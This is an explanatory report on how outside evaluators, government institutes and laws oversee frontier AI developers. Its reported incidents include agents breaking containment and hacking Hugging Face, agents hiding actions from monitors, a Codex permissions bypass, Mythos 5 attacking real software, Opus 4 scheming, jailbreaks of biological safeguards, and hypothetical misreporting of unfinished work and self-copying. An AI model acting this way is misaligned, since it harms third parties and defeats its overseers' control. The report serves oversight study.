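Anthropic's terms are better on time, dates and staff, even though its incidents involved far fewer agents. But Anthropic announced the terms before the work was done, and the Hugging Face case shows how much can change once investigators start asking for records. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. The Indian Express pointed out that METR's November report on Anthropic's research was a separate project.

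Anthropic found a fourth break-in before METR had read any transcripts. The company had used AI to find the test runs it needed to check for break-ins, but the search missed some runs that had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missing runs in August while gathering material for METR, and found the break-in, which dated from January, among them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

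## Can an outside team stop a model, and to whom does it answer?

No terms published by early December 2026 let an outside team stop a frontier developer from training, using or releasing a model. METR's investigators could describe what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, but they could not order OpenAI to switch anything off. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, comes closest to having a veto.

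### From a finding to a decision

Suppose Transluce discovers that a model OpenAI uses only internally often reports unfinished work as finished, and that OpenAI's tests miss this. Transluce would first tell the OpenAI staff it works with. Those staff could improve the tests, retrain the model, restrict its use or do nothing.

Transluce can take disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions" to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. A dispute over whether a model is safe may not count as a disagreement about conditions. But the committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including any about internal models that Transluce can't publish.

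When OpenAI considers releasing a model, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and management decides. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and records why it considers the risks acceptable. Outside experts inform that record "as available and appropriate". An evaluator's finding is therefore one piece of evidence among many, and OpenAI decides how much weight to give it.

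OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework commits it to working with third parties on evaluations and tests of safeguards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out that the newer framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The weaker wording is in the document with legal force, because OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law if it breaks the newer framework.

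Employees make many decisions about training and internal use long before anyone proposes a release. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to the hacking test that later led to the Hugging Face break-in. But they advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. A veto over releases would not have helped, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI was using internally.

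Reuters did not report any way for METR to reach Anthropic's board. Charnock and colleagues recommend that every developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. The developer would publish a plan stating which recommendations it intended to adopt and would report its progress.

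Anthropic's policy may also give a bad finding less force than it once did. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. If Calvin is right, METR could show that Anthropic's argument for a model's safety fails, and Anthropic could still carry on without breaking its policy.

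### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, so it can act on a finding that management would rather ignore. These powers come from agreements that OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed it to restructure in October 2025. When OpenAI's directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests.

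The committee has used its authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's frequent requests for more information or data before its final review had also caused delays, and that the committee had met no pushback.

This is the best public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI's management can slow a release. But Not For Private Gain noted that details of when and why the committee acted are missing. It isn't known whether an outside evaluator's findings prompted either request. The lack of pushback is encouraging, but it would mean more if the public knew how long the delays were and what OpenAI lost because of them.

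The committee also seems poorly equipped for the job. It consists of part-time directors, and in September 2026 there was no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The restructuring agreements required a second such director within a year, but OpenAI had not yet named one. If the committee received several reports as long as METR and Redwood Research's 61-page report on monitoring, it would struggle to check management's answers without technical staff.

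It is also unclear what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but not whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain agents. Not For Private Gain is a committed critic, but most of its complaints here concern missing information, which OpenAI could supply. Publishing the document that defines the committee's authority would at least show which decisions count as "safety and security" and need the committee's approval.

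### What outside findings have changed

There is good evidence that outside teams have changed safeguards. In 2025 the US government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws after the product's release, and its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the case as an example of outsiders helping the company find and fix security holes.

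The exercise METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 also led to repairs. According to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, the two researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex programming agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. Evaluators should have the right to retest fixes, since a patch can close one route and leave a similar one open.

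The clearest case of an evaluator opposing a release dates from May 2025. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version, found high rates of scheming and deception, and advised against deploying it inside or outside the company. Anthropic released a later version and said it had mitigated the underlying problem. Apollo's advice was not binding, and Anthropic might have made the same changes without it, because it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests.

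Other findings changed only what a developer wrote, as with Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage. Such changes can improve the argument for a model's safety, which is useful to readers, but they don't make the model safer.

### To whom does the team answer?

An outside team has obligations to several parties, and they have very different means of enforcing them.

| Answers to | What the team owes | What can happen if it fails |
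|---|---|---|
| The developer | Confidentiality, secure handling of data, and work within the agreed scope | The developer can end its access or sue for breach of contract |
| The developer's board | Whatever the agreement promises, such as Transluce's unredacted findings | The board can complain, or stop relying on the team |
| A government | Obedience to the law, including lawful demands for evidence. Government testers also owe their superiors the work they are assigned | A court can punish a private team. Officials can replace a government team's leaders or cut its budget |
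| Funders | Use of the money for the agreed purpose | They can stop funding it |
| The public | Honest reports, and disclosure of its terms and conflicts of interest | It loses credibility, but readers usually can't compel it to publish anything |

An evaluator's obligations to the developer are the most precise and the easiest to enforce. A developer can immediately cut off access for an evaluator that reveals a trade secret, but the public may not find out for years, if ever, that an evaluator wrote a timid report. The AI Evaluator Forum's standards and METR's practice of publishing its terms help, but they depend largely on evaluators' willingness to police themselves.

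Making a team answer to a government instead would protect it from developers but expose it to politics. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Critics feared the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money, and both could happen.

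These obligations can also conflict. If a developer demands silence about a danger the public would want to know about, the contract favours the developer.

### May an evaluator warn a government?

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model has been copying itself to outside servers. The developer's managers insist this is harmless, and its board does nothing.

No announced agreement requires the evaluator to report concerns to a government. Charnock and colleagues think that, once embedded assessment has matured, particularly serious or unresolved concerns should go to an appropriate government body if the developer's own procedures have failed. For now, they suggest that contracts preserve any whistleblowing rights the law already gives.

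Whether an evaluator may tell a government about a dangerous model depends on the contract and the country. A broad confidentiality clause could cover conversations with officials. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person from trade-secret liability for giving a secret to an official in confidence solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. But a model may be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. An evaluator who reported such a model would need an exception in the contract or would have to rely on a court refusing to enforce the clause.

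Retaliation is another problem. Whistleblower laws often protect employees from their own employers, but an embedded evaluator works in the developer's office while another organisation pays their salary. The developer can't fire the evaluator, but it can sue, end the access or choose a different team next time.

Charnock and colleagues propose a "safe harbour", a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Companies already make similar promises to security researchers who report flaws in their software. A safe harbour would protect an evaluator who tested a system aggressively and reported the results through the agreed process. It might not protect one who went outside that process to warn an official, which is when protection would matter most. In either case, the developer could still choose not to invite the evaluator back.

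An employee who alerts the evaluator has even less protection. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who aren't on the approved list, so the company may learn who came forward before Apollo hears the concern. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, few employees would want to take that risk. They would be safer if evaluators could hear such warnings in private and pass them to the committee without naming the source.

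A contract could also specify when an evaluator may go to a government. The definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework already includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. The contract could let an evaluator report a credible risk of that size to a named agency, in confidence, if the developer had not dealt with it within two days. The parties would still argue about which risks were credible, but an evaluator acting in good faith would know that it was allowed to report them.

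### Should evaluators have a veto?

The argument for giving an outside team a veto is that its findings would bind the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in development decisions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. If METR had a veto, Anthropic would have to satisfy METR before a launch, however much money was at stake.

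Gyges's objection would apply to a contractual veto too. A developer could end the veto by ending the contract, unless the contract ran for a fixed term and a court would enforce it. A dependable veto would probably need a law behind it, but governments' powers to block models are still at an early stage.

A veto would also make it less clear who was responsible for a model. If a team of six approved a model after four months and the model then caused a disaster, the developer would cite the approval in its defense, even though it had built the model, chosen the safeguards and known far more about both than the team did. The evaluator might approve only what it could prove safe, which at present would be very little, or let doubtful models through because a veto seemed too drastic.

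Mistaken vetoes would be common even with good tests. Suppose a team assesses 20 models, one of which is dangerous, and its tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team vetoed every flagged model, it would block on average 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its vetoes would be wrong. That may be acceptable if the danger is grave enough, but a nonprofit's researchers have no obvious authority to decide that for everyone else.

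Developers would also be less willing to let evaluators in. Four of them agreed to METR's Frontier Risk Report on terms that allowed each to withdraw silently, and the report could at most embarrass them. Few would volunteer to admit a team that could delay a product worth billions of dollars. For now this objection is probably decisive, though it would not apply if the law required developers to admit evaluators.

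A temporary hold would keep much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. An evaluator that found a serious danger could pause a release for, say, ten working days. During that time the board's safety committee would have to decide whether to proceed, and publish its reasons with any necessary redactions. The decision would remain the developer's, and a false alarm would delay the release by two weeks. Holds on internal use would have to be shorter and take effect sooner. If an evaluator had been able to pause OpenAI's hacking test for two days on 27 June, someone would have had time to ask why agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating with each other.

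## How do government testing teams work across borders?

Governments can pass the laws needed for a dependable veto, but their own testing teams still rely mostly on invitations. The best-known teams are CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI began in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. AISI began in 2023 and is a research organisation inside Britain's science ministry.

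### Which agreements are in force?

CAISI's first agreements were memoranda of understanding with no legal force, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models.

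AISI's agreements are also voluntary. Microsoft announced one the same month, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Google DeepMind works with AISI as part of a wider agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, in which the company also promises British scientists priority access to its research tools.

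| Developer | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agreement from August 2024, apparently renegotiated by May 2026 | Tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agreement from August 2024, apparently renegotiated by May 2026 | Tested GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement announced in May 2026 | Was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 |
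| Microsoft | Agreement announced in May 2026 | Agreement announced in May 2026 |
| xAI | Agreement announced in May 2026 | The UK government declined to discuss access in January 2026 |

A company can stop sending models under a voluntary agreement without breaking any law, so recent tests are better evidence that the agreement still works than signatures are. The public doesn't hear about all the tests. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such things (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

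The United States also has a more secretive channel. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, to design a system for reviewing frontier models. Developers would give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The White House decided to keep the details secret (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*), and the NSA's deputy director did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

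The review is formally voluntary, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". It does not name the models or explain what rejection involved. If the report is right, government reviewers can influence releases in a way no nonprofit can, and do so without the public knowing.

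### What a government tester knows

A government team can use threat intelligence, which is what spies and police have learned about attackers' plans and methods. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a hostile group has spent a year trying to sabotage a certain type of water pump and keeps failing at one step. A tester with a security clearance (official permission to see secrets) could check whether a new model supplies that step. Without that intelligence, METR would have to test general hacking skills and might miss this specific risk.

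CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce. AISI recruits some of its staff from the intelligence agencies and works with Britain's security services, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

A government team's classified knowledge makes its test results harder to share. Like a nonprofit, the team negotiates redactions with the developer, but it may also need its own government's permission to publish. It may be unable to tell the developer why it ran a test, or to show the result to a foreign colleague who lacks the right clearance.

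Governments also have uses for a dangerous model. A commentary in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argued that the real value of the American review was early knowledge of what was coming, including tools for cyberattack and defence, which a government would want to keep private. De Mooy accepted the need for some secrecy but pointed out that the United States has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. That seems a fair compromise, because a developer could learn which abilities trigger a review without learning how the NSA tests for them.

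### What the two institutes did at OpenAI in 2025

The UK and US institutes started out as close partners. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

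In September 2025 OpenAI published an account of its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help develop an attack on ChatGPT Agent itself. The attack relied on two vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of hearing about them.

AISI's work took longer and needed more access. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models, and its internal rules on biological misuse. AISI could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitored conversations, which helped it see why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. OpenAI turned off some safeguards so that AISI could test others separately, and also turned off the system that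 bans suspicious accounts.

AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to answer almost any forbidden request. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

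UK AISI agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. But OpenAI wrote the account, and did not specify whether any of the reported weaknesses remained. The work was also closer to advice than to an audit. UK AISI said its purpose was to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers improve their security, neither of which requires a public verdict on the company.

### Results from 2026

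AISI published its most striking result of the year after testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, this one had no planted route for the attacker.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had failed every time. Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median cost was $168. A model that succeeds 75% of the time would have about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the result was very unlikely to be luck.

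The tested models lacked the safeguards in the public versions, so the result describes what an attacker could do after getting past them. AISI said the models could probably do more than its test had shown. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the findings to advise businesses to take old systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A nonprofit could have run the same test, but it would have struggled to turn the result into official advice so directly.

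In October, AISI's researchers also published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during one of AISI's own tests. They recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers behaved similarly.

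The study weakens a common excuse for bad behaviour in tests, that the model knew the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI deserves credit for publishing this about a test it had failed to contain. CAISI, by contrast, had stopped publishing its research by November.

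### How Britain lost access and got it back

In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

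By then the US government had already shown how easily such access could be lost. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred anyone who was not a US national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered even foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ChinaTalk reported that the department issued the order in a private "is-informed" letter, which it uses to tell a particular company that an export needs a licence. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The department began relaxing the ban two weeks later and lifted it at the end of the month.

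Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic explained only that the model was available to a set of US organisations.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official defended the request by saying that the developers were American and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK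 agency*.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* pointed out that the order of 2 June had already envisaged a preview for the US government before any other "trusted partner", so the request may simply have applied existing policy. But the policy was secret, and AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in mid-October whether the American framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

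Britain got its access back that month after lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) noted that in November AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release.

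A government may reasonably want to repair its own networks before others see a new hacking tool, but testing first can easily leave other governments no time to test before release. If American officials use their full 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31, AISI gets no useful time unless the developer postpones the launch. Testing in parallel, as the two institutes had done with o1, would avoid this.

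### Consent, home-country law and market power

AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards was productive because OpenAI agreed to provide prototypes, special settings and weekly meetings. A law could hardly have listed these in advance. But OpenAI can withdraw its consent, and its home government can overrule the company.

Home-country law can apply to a developer's staff, computers and unreleased models, including models the developer never intends to sell. For most leading developers, that means American law. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. British law could apply to its London staff, though not necessarily to models or records that Google keeps in the United States. The June ban also showed that home-country law can have overly broad effects, since American customers lost the models too.

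A government without a leading developer can still control its own market by making testing a condition of sale. The EU has given itself the legal power to evaluate models. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called for a UK regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for release. It argued that AISI had excellent technical staff but relied on voluntary cooperation and had no link to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation.

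Such a law would give AISI more leverage with companies, but not with the US government. If Britain required a test that an American export order prohibited, the developer would almost certainly obey the American order and keep the model out of Britain. British businesses would lose a useful product, and AISI still wouldn't get to test the model. Control over access to the British market also does little to help AISI test a model that a developer uses only inside its own offices in California.

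American commercial interests may restrain Washington more than British law could. In August a group of US senators warned that sudden cuts in access might lead companies and governments to adopt Chinese models instead, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). A month earlier, British MPs had concluded that even allies could cut the UK off, in a report summarised in MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

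Countries in Britain's position can also pool what they learn. AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed in May to share information on frontier models and their research findings, as the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* announced. Germany decided in June to set up its own institute, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. Sharing should reduce duplicated work, but it can't give Britain or Australia access to an American model that neither has.

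### When governments disagree about disclosure

Two governments with access to the same model may disagree about what to reveal. Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased American model can take control of a common brand of hospital scanner. British officials want to warn hospitals immediately. American officials want 60 days to protect military hospitals that use the scanner, and the developer wants silence until it releases the model.

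The public announcements of the agreements don't explain who would decide. AISI could warn British hospitals under British law, but it might then lose access to the next model, so it would probably wait. Security researchers face a similar conflict, and they often give a software company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. Governments could agree on a shorter period for AI findings and allow confidential warnings during that period to anyone in immediate danger.

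A home government may also try to control the research. In December 2026, news emerged that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on weaknesses in encryption and leave further work to tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency (HeadTopics, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*). VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the results, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. An outside evaluator, especially a foreign one, would be unlikely to join such a team without the NSA's approval.

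### Delegated tests and downloadable models

A government can delegate testing to a private company instead of building a large team. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) made such an agreement with Scale AI, which supplies training data. The institute and Scale's research arm would jointly design tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and programming, and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could volunteer to take the tests once and could choose to share the results with an international network of government institutes.

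Delegating tests to Scale could spare developers from repeating similar tests in ten countries, and spare governments the cost of equipment. But developers could choose who saw their results, which made the results much less useful for oversight. If ten developers took a test and the three with the most alarming results kept them private, the institutes would see only seven reassuring reports. Scale also sold training data to the companies it would be testing, and Meta bought 49% of Scale later that year. A government that delegates testing should at least receive every result, and should choose a tester that has no other business with the developers.

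Delegation is also difficult when tests rely on threat intelligence, because a government can't easily give secret test questions to a private firm, let alone a foreign one. Better technology may help. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If a tester could run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material, governments would have fewer reasons to refuse each other access.

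CAISI's and AISI's announced agreements are all with American-owned developers. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so a government can download these models, run them on its own machines and retrain them to remove the safeguards without asking the company or the Chinese government. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of open-source models where relevant.

This is better access for studying what a model can do than AISI usually gets from an American company. But it comes only after release, when criminals can download the model too, and it doesn't include the training data, the staff or any model the company has kept back. A foreign government would again need the developer's consent for those, and probably the Chinese government's. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, would not name its outside testers,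 so the public can't tell whether a government team was among them.

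## When does the law require outside evaluation?

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires frontier developers to hire an outside evaluator. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and EU officials can already evaluate a model themselves or appoint experts to do it. Most other arrangements are voluntary, and Congress has not passed any of the federal bills.

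| | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice | Commission evaluation under the EU AI Act | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The six companies that signed | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Who picks the evaluator | The company | The company | The Commission | The company |
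| What it must see | Not specified | Enough of the model and its documentation for a proper test | Whatever the Commission specifies, which can include source code | Evidence of compliance and of internal controls |
| Who receives the report | A committee of the company's board | The EU's AI Office | The Commission | The public and two state authorities, after redaction |
| Penalty | None | None under the Code, but fines under the Act | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

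### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

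Under the accord, companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any faults. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

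The accord leaves out most of what evaluators spent the autumn negotiating. Business Standard pointed out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. It also sets no minimum for access, time or publication. A company could claim to have complied after hiring a consultant for a week to check one monitoring system and showing the result to its board committee.

Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it in November when announcing its agreements with four assessors. The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

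### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which pose what the law calls systemic risk. These developers must evaluate their models and attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act does not require outsiders to do any of the testing. The expectation that they will comes from the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply.

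A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to its own testing. After release, it must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, so they can keep looking for dangers.

The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the developer can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

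The exception for safe models is sensible for minor updates, and few genuinely new frontier models should qualify. The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse, because the developer runs the search and judges the applicants. A developer that offered a low fee and poor access might well find nobody. A settled definition of a qualified evaluator would help, and the European Commission has been consulting experts on what qualifications and independence to require.

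OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

The Commission can also choose the evaluator instead of the developer. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation. They can get access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and a developer that refuses can be fined, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*. A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, covers how the Commission selects experts and protects confidential information, according to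 the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Experts appointed this way don't need the developer to invite them back, which removes one of the most persistent threats to an evaluator's independence. The fines are also large enough to matter, since a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

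The Commission has used only its milder powers so far. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of questions about safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. In another set, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

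A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October and, as of early December, does not appear to have announced a fine or an evaluation of its own.

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would be enough for six teams the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, if all the staff worked only on those teams. The unit can also call on the scientific panel's 60 members, whom Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes as independent experts. Even so, the Commission will probably have to save full evaluations for a few serious cases.

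### Illinois goes further than California and New York

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a common template. Developers must publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and controlling catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents.

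California and New York do not require an outside audit. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

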